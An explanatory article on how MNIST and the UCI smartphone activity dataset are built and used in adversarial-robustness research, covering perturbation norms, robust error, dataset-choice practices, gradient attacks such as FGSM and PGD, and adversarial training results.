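# MNIST and the UCI smartphone activity dataset as test beds for robustness research

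## What the two datasets contain and what robustness means

MNIST is a set of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. UCI-HAR is a set of 10,299 short motion recordings of 30 people who wore a smartphone at the waist. MNIST dates from 1994 and UCI-HAR from 2012, so both are old by the standards of machine learning. Each comes with a classification task, in which a program called a classifier receives one image or recording and assigns it one label. The labels are the digits 0 to 9 for MNIST and six activities, such as walking and sitting, for UCI-HAR.

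Researchers use both datasets to study robustness, the degree to which a classifier's answers stay correct when its inputs change in a specified way. They attack classifiers trained on the data, build defences, prove that certain input changes cannot make the answers wrong, and try out software-testing tools. Neither dataset was designed for this research, and the way the data were prepared affects what a robustness result means.

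### MNIST

The digits come from a large collection of handwritten characters that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in two parts. Census Bureau employees wrote the part that NIST designated for training classifiers, and high-school students wrote the part for testing them. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database*, the page on which they distribute the data, that the employees' digits are much cleaner and easier to recognise, so the outcome of an experiment depended on which part was used for training and which for testing. Systems with error rates below 1% on the employees' digits got about 10% of the students' digits wrong.

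LeCun and colleagues therefore mixed the two parts; the M in MNIST stands for "modified". They divided the students' digits, some 58,500 from 500 writers, by writer: those of the first 250 students went into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set. That gave nearly 30,000 digits on each side, and digits by Census employees filled both sets up to 60,000. No writer appears in both. In the end the creators released only 10,000 of the test digits, possibly, as Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, suggest, because the full set was annoyingly slow to handle on the computers of the time. (Yadav and Bottou also reconstructed the 50,000 digits that had gone missing.)

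NIST's originals are black-and-white images of 128 × 128 pixels. LeCun and colleagues shrank each digit to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box, keeping its proportions. The shrinking produced greys along the edges of the strokes. They then placed the digit in a 28 × 28 pixel image, with its centre of mass (the average position of its ink) in the middle. Each image is a list of 784 numbers from 0 (white paper) to 255 (black ink). Yadav and Bottou found a rounding error in the centring step that leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. A classifier trained on correctly centred digits does substantially worse on the standard test set.

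The order of the test images can matter too. Yadav and Bottou traced the digits to their writers and found that students wrote the first 5,001, while only 48 Census employees wrote the remaining 4,999. LeCun and colleagues describe the reverse order, with the first 5,000 being the clean images from NIST's training part. Proofs of robustness take a lot of computing time, so researchers often run them on a small number of images from the start of a test set. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), for instance, uses the first 100 test images that a classifier gets right. On MNIST, a sample chosen this way contains only students' handwriting.

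LeCun and colleagues offered MNIST to people who want to try learning methods on real data with "minimal efforts on preprocessing and formatting". Their page lists test errors from 12% for a linear classifier down to 0.23% for a committee of 35 neural networks.

### UCI-HAR

The name UCI HAR combines the initials of the University of California, Irvine, whose repository hosts the data, with those of "human activity recognition". In *A Public Domain Dataset for Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones*, Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2013) wanted to give researchers public data for comparing methods and to find out whether an ordinary phone could replace special motion sensors strapped to the body.

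The 30 volunteers in the UCI dataset, aged 19 to 48, wore a Samsung Galaxy S II at the waist and followed a set programme of standing, sitting, lying down, walking, and going up and down stairs. Each stretch lasted 12 or 15 seconds, with five-second pauses in between. Everyone did the programme twice, first with the phone on the left side of the belt and then with it placed as they preferred. The sessions took place in a laboratory, but the researchers asked the volunteers to move freely so that the data would look more natural. The researchers filmed the sessions and labelled the data by hand from the video, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012).

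The phone's accelerometer measures acceleration and its gyroscope measures speed of rotation, each along three axes and 50 times a second. Anguita and colleagues first cleaned these readings with a median filter, which removes isolated spikes, and a low-pass filter, which removes vibrations faster than 20 per second. This removes little of the movement, because 99% of the energy of human body motion lies below 15 vibrations per second. They then used another filter to split the acceleration into two parts. They took the part below 0.3 vibrations per second to be gravity and the rest to be the movement of the body. They also computed how fast the acceleration and the rotation change (the rate of change of acceleration is called "jerk") and the size of each signal regardless of direction.

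Next the researchers cut the signals into windows of 128 readings, or 2.56 seconds, each starting halfway through the one before. They chose this length so that every window would hold a full cycle of two steps, even for an elderly or disabled person walking at half the average pace. People walk at 90 to 130 steps a minute, so at half the average of 110, two steps take about 2.2 seconds. The length also suits the fast Fourier transform, the standard algorithm for breaking a signal down into its frequencies, because 128 is a power of two. With the frequency versions included, every window yields 17 signals.

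Anguita and colleagues computed 561 numbers, called features, from these signals for each window. *Feature Selection* (2016), a copy of the file that documents the features, lists many kinds, including averages, spreads, largest and smallest values, correlations between axes, the energy in particular frequency bands, and the angles between average directions of movement and of gravity. Finally, they scaled the features, and *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones Dataset*, the note by Reyes-Ortiz, Anguita and colleagues that accompanies the files, states that every feature lies between −1 and 1.

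The creators then split the data at random by person. According to Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, the training set has 7,352 windows from 21 people, and the test set has 2,947 windows from the other 9. Researchers still use this split, for example in *Signature-Based Feature Learning for Human Activity Recognition* (2026). A split that keeps all of one person's recordings on the same side is called a grouped split. It matters here because neighbouring windows share half their readings, so splitting the windows at random would put near-copies of the training data into the test set. Pebrianto (2026), in *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods*, found that random splitting raised one neural network's score by 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1.

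On the official split, Anguita and colleagues reached an accuracy of 96% with a support vector machine, a standard classifier from before the rise of deep learning. It recognised all 537 windows of lying down but mislabelled 57 of the 491 windows of sitting as standing. The researchers attributed this confusion to the phone's position at the waist, where the two postures look much alike.

The release also contains the filtered sensor readings themselves, in nine channels of 128 readings, and many studies feed these to a neural network and ignore the 561 features. Pebrianto used all nine channels, which makes 1,152 numbers per window; the signature study used six, which makes 768. Two papers can therefore both report a result "on UCI-HAR" and have given their classifiers quite different inputs, and a limit on how much an attacker may change one kind of input does not carry over to the other.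 (The creators later published an extended version with labels for the transitions between postures. Shalby and Roveri (2025), in *Dendron*, used it with the same numbers of people, 21 for training and 9 for testing.)

### Robustness to a stated set of changes

The literature review *A.I. Robustness* (2022) concludes that robustness is ill-defined because researchers in different branches of machine learning mean different things by it. In *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021) state the basic idea that a classifier is not robust if it gives two very similar inputs different labels. A usable definition therefore has to specify which inputs count as similar.

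Write f for the classifier, x for an input and y for its correct label, and let S(x) be the set of all altered versions of x that the test allows. The classifier is robust at x if

f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x).

Each choice of S(x) defines a different robustness property. A classifier can withstand every small change to a digit's grey levels and still fail when the digit is tilted, so calling it "robust" without specifying S(x) means very little.

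Most work on these two datasets defines the set by distance. It allows every x′ for which

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where the double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. Researchers call this local robustness, since it concerns the neighbourhood of one input at a time. If an altered input within the budget makes the classifier go wrong, it is an adversarial example. A proof that no change within the budget alters the classifier's answer on a given input is a certificate.

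Two norms dominate. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)². Berthier and colleagues also use L0, which counts how many numbers have changed at all and is not strictly a norm. The three rank the same changes very differently, as some examples on an MNIST image show, with pixel values divided by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1:

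| Change to the image | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every pixel moves by 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 784 |
| One pixel goes from white to black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seven pixels go from white to black | 1 | 2.65 | 7 |

Under L∞ the first change is by far the smallest. Under L2 it is the largest.

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) ran experiments on both datasets under the L∞ norm, with ε = 0.1 for MNIST and ε = 0.05 for UCI-HAR. An ε of 0.1 lets each MNIST pixel change by up to about 25 of the 255 grey levels. On a scale from 0 for white paper to 255 for black ink, a white pixel can darken to 25 and a black pixel can fade to 230. All 784 pixels can change at once, each in its own direction, but none can change from white to black.

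A limit of 0.05 allows a scaled motion feature with a value of 0.30 to become anything from 0.25 to 0.35. The scale runs from −1 to 1, so this is 2.5% of its width in either direction, compared with 10% for the MNIST pixel. The physical size of the change depends on the feature. If the scaling puts the smallest raw value at −1 and the largest at 1, a feature that originally ran from 0 to 2 g (g being the acceleration of gravity) can move by 0.05 g. For a feature that measures an angle or an entropy, the same limit corresponds to a change in that quantity instead. The changes are also made to statistics computed at the end of the processing chain, and nobody can adjust these one by one by moving a phone.

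Distance is a convenient but crude stand-in for similarity. A digit shifted sideways by one pixel is still recognisable to any reader, but many pixels along the edges of the strokes change from white to nearly black. The L∞ size of the change is then close to 1, ten times the usual budget. Wong and Kolter acknowledge this problem, pointing to earlier work that fooled image classifiers with simple rotations and translations, and a face-recognition system with specially made glasses. A small L∞ budget covers none of these changes.

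Researchers score a classifier on a test set by its robust error, the share of inputs that it already gets wrong or would get wrong after some change within the budget. Inputs that are wrong from the start must count, because otherwise a program that called every image a 7 would score perfectly by never changing its answer. Researchers usually can't compute the exact robust error, but they can bound it. An attack that finds adversarial examples gives a lower bound, and certificates for correctly classified inputs give an upper bound. If an attack brings the number of wrong answers to 4 in 100 images and certificates cover 94, the robust error is between 4% and 6%, with two images undecided.

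Not all papers count this way. Bhagoji and colleagues report an adversarial success rate as a percentage of only the inputs that the classifier gets right without interference. Their percentages therefore measure something different from Wong and Kolter's robust errors, even when the dataset and budget are the same.

A robustness result can depend heavily on the size of the budget, so a result for only one budget can be misleading. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports attempts to certify a classifier on 100 images against shear, which slants the picture. The proof succeeded for 76 images with a budget of 0.1, but for only 4 with a budget of 0.2. Some of that drop may come from the proof method, which had a 20-minute limit and can miss certificates that exist.

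### Attack, noise and distribution shift

*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of robustness by intent. Adversarial robustness concerns input changes designed to mislead a model, and non-adversarial robustness concerns changes from causes such as sensor noise, image compression and bad weather.

The difference is larger than it may sound, because an attacker looks for the worst change in the allowed set while noise picks one blindly. Take a very simple classifier that multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and decides by whether the sum exceeds a threshold. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε pushes every input in the harmful direction and moves the sum by

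ε (|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

Now let noise push every input by the same ε, up or down on the toss of a coin. Most of the pushes cancel, and the typical movement of the sum (its standard deviation) is only

ε √(w₁² + … + w_d²).

If all the weights are of equal size, the attacker's effect is √d times that of random noise, which is 28 times for the 784 pixels of MNIST and about 24 times for the 561 features of UCI-HAR. A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but it can also pass thousands of random trials and still fail under an attack of the same size. A certificate for a correct answer does cover random noise, as long as the noise stays within the budget.

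Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It concerns whole populations of inputs, whereas attacks and noise change individual inputs. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) separates shifts that bring in new classes from shifts in the appearance of familiar ones. For UCI-HAR, a user who starts cycling would introduce a new class, while a user who walks with the phone in a coat pocket would change how a familiar class appears in the data. A shift can be deliberate, as when an attacker causes it, or accidental, as when users' habits change.

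Some researchers imitate such shifts by transforming the test data. *Learning with Category-Equivariant Architectures for Human Activity Recognition* (2025) changes every UCI-HAR window in three ways. It shifts the window in time by up to 18 readings (about a third of a second), multiplies each sensor's signal by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.4, and rotates the whole recording as if the phone had been in a random orientation. These changes are much larger than an ε of 0.05. Turning the phone upside down, for example, changes a steady reading of +1 g to −1 g. They also have a physical meaning, unlike small independent changes to the 561 features. But readings that slide off one end of the window come back in at the other, which doesn't happen in a real recording, and a phone on a belt seldom takes up most of the orientations that a random rotation produces.

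MNIST was created to remove a distribution shift. Census employees wrote NIST's original training digits and students wrote its test digits, and this difference hurt accuracy. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two groups in both the training and test sets, which made comparisons between learning methods fairer. As a result, the official test measures how well a classifier reads digits by new writers from the same mixture. It doesn't measure the harder task of reading students' digits after training only on those of Census employees.

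### Test bed and proxy

Researchers can use a dataset as a test bed, to try out a method under controlled conditions, or as a proxy, whose results are supposed to predict results somewhere else, such as in a finished product. Suppose a new defence halves the robust error on MNIST at ε = 0.1. If MNIST is a test bed, this result shows that the defence does what its designers intended on a problem with 784 inputs and a stated set of changes. Researchers who treat MNIST as a proxy might conclude that the defence would also protect a bank's cheque reader. They would need further evidence that cheques resemble MNIST digits and that the damage or fraud the bank faces resembles small changes in grey levels.

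The overview *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) makes the same point in statistical terms: the distribution a model meets in use may differ from the one on which its developers tested it in the laboratory. For UCI-HAR, we can say fairly precisely where the two might differ. None of the nine people in the test set appear in the training set, so the official score does measure how well a classifier works on new people. But those nine wore the same model of phone in the same place on the body, and followed the same programme in the same laboratory, as the 21 people in the training set.

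## Why researchers choose these datasets: reasons given and patterns of use

Researchers who use MNIST or UCI-HAR usually explain the choice in a sentence or two, if at all. The most common reasons are that the datasets take few resources to use and allow comparison with earlier work. Few researchers argue that the digits or motion recordings resemble the data a classifier would receive in a finished product.

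### The reasons authors give

Bhagoji and colleagues, who proposed a defence against adversarial examples, gave more reasons for their choice of datasets than most researchers do. They described MNIST as a common "sanity-check" for new classifiers. They chose it because other researchers had already studied attacks on it extensively, and because it is easy to see what a defence does to a picture of a digit. They added UCI-HAR to show that their defence also works on a different dataset and application.

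Adding UCI-HAR helps researchers check whether a defence works on images only because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. The 561 motion features have no such layout, so success on both datasets makes that explanation less likely, although two datasets are still a tiny sample of possible applications. UCI-HAR lacks one of MNIST's advantages, because nobody can look at 561 altered statistics and tell whether the person is still walking.

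Low computing requirements matter because robustness experiments repeat the same work many times. An attack on one image may need dozens of passes through the network, and researchers run it on thousands of images at several attack budgets. Bhagoji and colleagues ran their experiments on a single desktop computer. In *FuzzInsight* (2026), a study of tools that search for errors by generating altered inputs, the MNIST network reached 98.98% accuracy after 50 passes through the training data, while the network for CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, reached 74.00% after 200. According to *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), developers start with MNIST because it is so simple, and researchers use it to "rapidly assess prototypal solutions" for testing.

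Researchers also choose these datasets because they can compare their results with existing ones. *DeepGD* (2023), which presents a way of selecting test inputs, uses datasets and networks similar to those used for the methods it is compared with. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* reuses the weights of an MNIST network that others had trained. When two testing tools are run on the same trained network, the network can't be the reason they find different numbers of errors.

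Researchers sometimes take the perturbation budget from earlier work too. *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (2023) takes its budgets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) from an earlier paper, because both datasets are standard in work on attacks. It then applies the CIFAR-10 budget to two more datasets, on the grounds that the images have the same format. Reusing budgets makes results easier to compare, but it also means a budget can be adopted without anyone checking again whether a change of that size is small for the task at hand.

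### How often the datasets appear

Giray's *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020), a review of research on building and testing machine-learning software, gives the clearest count of how often researchers use MNIST. Giray searched six databases for "software engineering" combined with "machine learning" or "deep learning", checked at least the first 200 results of the longer lists, then followed references and citations and went through several conferences by hand. Of the 141 papers found up to the end of 2020, 93 contained an experiment or case study. MNIST appeared in 45 of the 93, CIFAR-10 in 31, and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, in 16. Only 57 of the 93 dealt with image classification, so if all the MNIST papers were among them, nearly four in five of those studies used MNIST.

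Giray included only papers from software-engineering venues. Much of the work on attacks and defences appears at machine-learning conferences, so the figure of 45 in 93 applies to testing research and may not hold for robustness research as a whole.

Researchers in this area use UCI-HAR much less often. Giray counted the whole UCI repository as one item, though UCI-HAR is only one of its datasets, and listed the repository below a set of driving images that 11 papers used.

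MNIST's rank among datasets varies in other fields. It comes first in *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (2024), a survey of 542 articles. A smaller review of tools that display what models do, *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023), found ImageNet in 9 papers, CIFAR-10 in 7 and MNIST in 6, out of about 52. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) covers 53 studies of natural damage to images, such as noise, blur and snow. It names ImageNet-C, a damaged version of ImageNet, as a common benchmark for this research.

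Larger datasets also lead in a more recent count. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) reviews 56 papers on augmentation, which means making altered copies of images, and gives ImageNet 18.56%, CIFAR-100 11.34% and CIFAR-10 10.31%. These percentages can't be shares of 56 papers, but they match 18, 11 and 10 out of 97, which suggests that the researchers counted every use of a dataset separately. MNIST is not in the top three. This may not reflect a decline since Giray's count, because the two reviews cover different kinds of research.

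The choice of dataset matters more when a paper uses only one or two. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, found that most papers used only one or two, and suggested the resources needed to train and test models as one reason. The 93 papers in Giray's sample reported 184 datasets, an average of about two each.

### MNIST in 2026

Recent papers often use MNIST first and then move to harder datasets. *FuzzInsight*, for example, starts with MNIST, goes on to photographs of house numbers and traffic signs, and finishes with CIFAR-100.

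Other researchers use MNIST to demonstrate something already known. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, wanted an experiment that students could repeat, and chose MNIST because the weakness of its classifiers is well established and visible. Their small network reached 98.63% accuracy after two passes through the data. They then attacked it with two methods that use the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the network's error. When each pixel could change by at most 0.15 (the L∞ budget), one large step in the direction that increases error cut accuracy to 60.20%, and twenty small steps cut it to 32.47%. Rounding the altered images to 16 grey levels brought accuracy back up to only 46.56%.

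Hummel and colleagues also tested a second kind of data, text messages, by making a few fixed edits to spam, such as replacing letters with digits. None of the examples they showed got past the filter, and they concluded that vulnerability depends strongly on the kind of data. But a second dataset is good evidence of generality only if the test on it is equally hard, and the text edits, unlike the image attack, did not search for the most harmful change. The difference may therefore come from the attacks.

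Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, used MNIST to try out a new measure. They add random noise to the inputs many times and look for the smallest bound θ that satisfies

P(error under noise ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α,

with α set to 0.05. In other words, the network's average error on the test set stays at or below θ with a probability of at least 95%. They increased the noise from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and, for MNIST, disturbed a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the pixels on average. That makes about 400 combinations, each with its own set of random trials. They used 1,000 test images and considered that sufficient. Known baselines helped here as well: their network's accuracy of 97.9% lay within the 96% to 99% that others had reported for similar networks. Levene and Harris wanted this check because a robustness figure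 says little about a classifier that performs badly to begin with.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) studies how an attack unfolds on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. Durgule chose the dataset for its moderate difficulty and well-studied baselines, and kept the network small so that a complicated design would not obscure the result. For each model, Durgule recorded all 20 steps of an attack on 3,000 correctly classified images. The average error curves over these steps looked similar for two defended models whose robustness differed substantially, although some researchers hope to learn about robustness from how the error grows. The step at which each image was first misclassified separated the models better. A small dataset suits this kind of finding because one clear case is enough to show that a diagnostic can mislead.

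### What failure on an easy task shows

*Fashion-MNIST* (2017), the paper that announced the dataset of that name, quotes a saying among machine-learning researchers: "If it doesn't work on MNIST, it won't work at all." It adds that a method that does work on MNIST may still fail elsewhere. Together these remarks make up the main argument for small test beds. If any defence good enough for a hard task, such as recognising traffic signs from a moving car, would also succeed on MNIST, then researchers can spend an afternoon testing a defence on MNIST and discard it if it fails. If it succeeds, they still need to test it on a harder task.

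Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence is. Say half of all new defences would work on traffic signs, and all of these pass a test on MNIST. Of the defences that would not work on traffic signs, 80% pass as well, because MNIST is easy. The chance that a defence which passes will work on traffic signs is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56,

barely more than the 0.5 we started with. For a defence that fails, the chance drops to zero.

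The zero depends on a premise that authors seldom state: MNIST must be easier than the target in every respect that matters to the method. If 10% of the defences that work on traffic signs fail on MNIST, the chance after a failure is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) ≈ 0.33.

A researcher who discards every failure would then be throwing away a good defence one time in three.

High accuracy on MNIST shows that digits are easy to classify, but not that they are easy to defend against attacks. A defence that relies on colour or surface texture could fail on grey digits, which have neither, but still help with photographs. Attack budgets also differ. Hummel and colleagues used an ε of up to 0.30 on MNIST, while attacks on small colour photographs commonly use about 0.03 on the same scale. Withstanding changes ten times as large may be harder, even if the pictures are simpler.

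MNIST can be too easy to be useful for testing tools that look for errors. A network with 98.98% accuracy makes only 102 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, so a tool may do poorly because there is little to find. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* cites researchers who learned little about diagnosing and improving models from MNIST because it is so simple.

Researchers add UCI-HAR because it differs from images, so the argument that a method failing on an easy dataset will also fail on harder ones hardly applies to it. An image defence that fails on motion data may still work on images. The argument applies to MNIST only if MNIST is easier in the relevant respects, and researchers have to check this for each type of method by running the same methods on harder data.

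### Habit and comparability

Critics object that researchers use these datasets largely because other researchers do, a complaint older than MNIST. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) quotes Jaime Carbonell, who wrote in 1992, as editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, that researchers measured accuracy on the standard UCI datasets without regard to any larger task.

Some papers on software testing give popularity as their reason for choosing datasets. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) uses MNIST and three other datasets "because they are widely used in the literature". *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls its four datasets the most common in the field and cites a dozen papers in support, and later papers can now cite it for the same purpose.

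Cech, Wegen and colleagues (2024), in *Standardness Clouds Meaning*, looked at 15 papers that used MNIST and found only two that analysed whether it suited their purpose, one of which was Yadav and Bottou's reconstruction of MNIST. Cech and colleagues took the top results on Google Scholar from 2015 onwards and acknowledge that nobody could replicate the selection exactly, so the proportion is only a rough indication. They argue that a dataset usually becomes standard because it came first or featured in an influential paper, and that neither guarantees its quality or suitability for a new use.

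Han Xiao and colleagues at Zalando, an online clothing retailer, released Fashion-MNIST in August 2017. Zalando Research's *fashion mnist* page states the aim: "Seriously, we are talking about replacing MNIST." The University of Central Florida's *Fashion MNIST* page says that even older methods get very high accuracy on MNIST, and that researchers may have overused it. Fashion-MNIST contains 70,000 grey pictures of Zalando's products in ten classes, such as trousers, bags and ankle boots. The image size and the division into 60,000 training and 10,000 test images match MNIST, so a program written for one dataset can load the other from a different address.

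In *Fashion MNIST Year In Review* (2018), Xiao counted more than 250 academic papers on Fashion-MNIST after its first year. Researchers have mostly used it alongside MNIST, however, rather than as a replacement. *DeepGD* and *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* both use the two datasets, and in the survey of 542 visualisation articles MNIST still ranked first and Fashion-MNIST sixth. Fashion-MNIST is harder to classify, but it keeps the small greyscale format that sets MNIST apart from photographs.

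The habit extends well beyond digit datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021, *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*) examined which datasets machine-learning researchers used between 2015 and 2020, and found that use concentrated on fewer and fewer of them. The study covered 43,140 papers, according to a later summary by its first author (Koch, 2023, *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*). We would expect this trend if using a dataset leads others to use it, but also if researchers were independently settling on the best datasets, so concentration alone doesn't show that they are choosing badly.

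Defenders of shared datasets argue that results are comparable only if people use the same data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, says that MNIST's creators intended it for comparing methods from the start, and that the list of results on LeCun's page served as an informal leaderboard for several years. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for brain-inspired computing, also describes reuse as useful for tracking progress and avoiding more data collection. It found that the typical paper in that field cites just one dataset.

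Comparability with earlier results is a good reason to include MNIST when the rival methods have results only on MNIST. It is a weaker reason to use only MNIST, since CIFAR-10 results are also comparable once enough people report them. Using the same dataset doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *DeepGD* lists an accuracy of 87.85% for a LeNet-5 network on MNIST, while *FuzzInsight* reports 98.98% for the same type of network. If one testing tool finds more errors in the first network than another tool finds in the second, the difference may be due entirely to the networks.

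Researchers can compare their results with earlier work without relying only on the usual datasets. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examines coverage criteria, which score a set of tests by how much of a network's internal behaviour they exercise. It uses nine pairs of datasets and networks, including five that the inventors of such criteria had used and four that none of them had. The first five allow a direct comparison with the original claims, and the other four can show whether those claims depended on the inventors' choice of data.

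## Experiments that search for damaging changes to inputs

When an attack finds no errors in a classifier, either the classifier is robust or the search was poor, and researchers have found it hard to tell which, even on MNIST. Most attacks use the network's own gradient to guide the search.

### One step or many

A neural network's loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network's answer for the input x gets worse compared with the correct label y. Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights, θ, while leaving the images unchanged. An attacker instead changes an image to raise the loss, without altering the weights.

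Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, so that gᵢ is the rate at which the loss grows as pixel i gets darker. A small change δ then raises the loss by roughly δ₁g₁ + … + δ_d g_d. Under an L∞ budget, each pixel can move by at most ε, and the sum is largest when every pixel moves the full distance in the direction given by the sign of its own gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), proposed by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, makes exactly this change:

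x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The predicted rise in loss is ε (|g₁| + … + |g_d|), the same formula as for an attack on a weighted sum, with gradients in place of weights. For a network, the prediction is accurate only while the loss grows at a nearly constant rate. An ε of 0.3 moves a pixel almost a third of the way from white to black, and the gradient at the starting image may be a poor predictor of the loss that far away.

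Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.2 and ε is 0.3, it may take any value from 0 to 0.5, because pixel values cannot be negative. If a step takes it to 0.507, the projection returns it to 0.5. Researchers usually start from a random point within the budget and repeat the attack from several such points, because different starts can lead to different errors.

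Both methods fix the budget and look for an error within it. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed an attack that looks for the smallest change that produces an error. As they describe it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), the attack picks a wrong label t and minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ),

where Z holds the network's raw scores for the labels. The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second falls as label t overtakes its strongest rival, until t leads by the margin κ. If c is too small, the image hardly changes and keeps its label; if c is too large, it changes more than necessary, so the program tries a series of values. The result is a distance for each image, and from these distances a researcher can work out the error rate at any budget.

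### Training against the attack

An obvious defence is to train the network on attacked images. In 2017, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this idea, called adversarial training, as one optimisation problem:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

E stands for the average over the data. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted version of x with the highest loss. In the outer part, the defender chooses weights that keep the loss low even on this version. The training program takes a batch of images, runs PGD on them against the current network, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels. Because this changes the network, the program has to run a new attack for the next batch. With 40 attack steps per batch, training takes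 roughly 40 times as much computing as usual.

The method relies on the inner search getting close to the true maximum. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst input shows how to improve the weights against the worst case. But the theorem assumes a smooth loss and a search that has found the true maximum, and neither assumption holds exactly for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues therefore tested the search by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended in many different places but reached almost the same loss, with no outliers. This suggests that other attacks based on gradients won't find much worse images, though the runs could all have missed an isolated one.

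The training failed when the attack was too weak or the network too small. When Mądry and colleagues used FGSM for the inner search at a large ε, the network adapted to the narrow set of images that one step can produce and had no robustness against PGD. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify unaltered digits. Bhagoji and colleagues similarly found that training on attacked digits hardly helped a linear classifier.

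For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 0.3 and trained with 40 steps of 0.01. Without the defence, their network read 99.2% of the test digits correctly, and FGSM cut this to 6.4%. The network trained against PGD did much better:

| Attack at ε = 0.3 | Accuracy of the defended network |
| --- | --- |
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps from each of 20 starts | 90.4% |
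| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 89.3% |

FGSM gives a lower bound of 4.4% on the same network's robust error, and the longest attack gives a lower bound of 10.7%. Testing with FGSM alone would have missed more than half of the known errors.

To find out whether other people could do better, the researchers published a network trained in the same way as *mnist challenge* (2017) and invited attacks on it. Once they had released its weights, PGD with 100 steps and 50 starts reduced its accuracy to 89.62%. The lowest figure on the list is 88.00%, which Siyuan Yi achieved in August 2021 with a method called Guided Local Attack. The organisers stopped taking entries in May 2022. Nearly four years of attempts therefore raised the known robust error from 10.4% to 12%, so the original evaluation had been close. That was unusual at the time. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards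 the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, wrote that basically all earlier defences had merely stopped existing attacks from finding small changes, usually by hiding the gradient. (On CIFAR-10, the method of Mądry and colleagues kept only 45.8% accuracy at a budget of 8/255; the top model on the public ranking RobustBench now keeps 73.71%.)

The 88.00% is the result for one network from 2017, and later defences may well do better. The test has changed less. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) still attacks MNIST with 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3, and adds AutoAttack, a standard series of attacks with fixed settings. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also uses AutoAttack on MNIST, at budgets of 0.1 and 0.3. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which measures how well AI systems can improve machine-learning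 methods, has them rewrite the inner attack and outer training loss of adversarial training for MNIST and two sets of colour photographs. The networks and the final attacks stay fixed, and PGD training is one of the five baselines.

### How thresholds protect digits

Mądry and colleagues looked inside their defended network to see what it had learned. The first layer had 32 filters, which normally combine each pixel with its neighbours. Only three were in use, and each had a single weight that was not zero. Such a filter handles every pixel separately and turns its value v into

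max(0, αv − β),

which is zero for any pixel paler than β/α. If an attacker darkens the white background slightly, nothing changes in the rest of the network.

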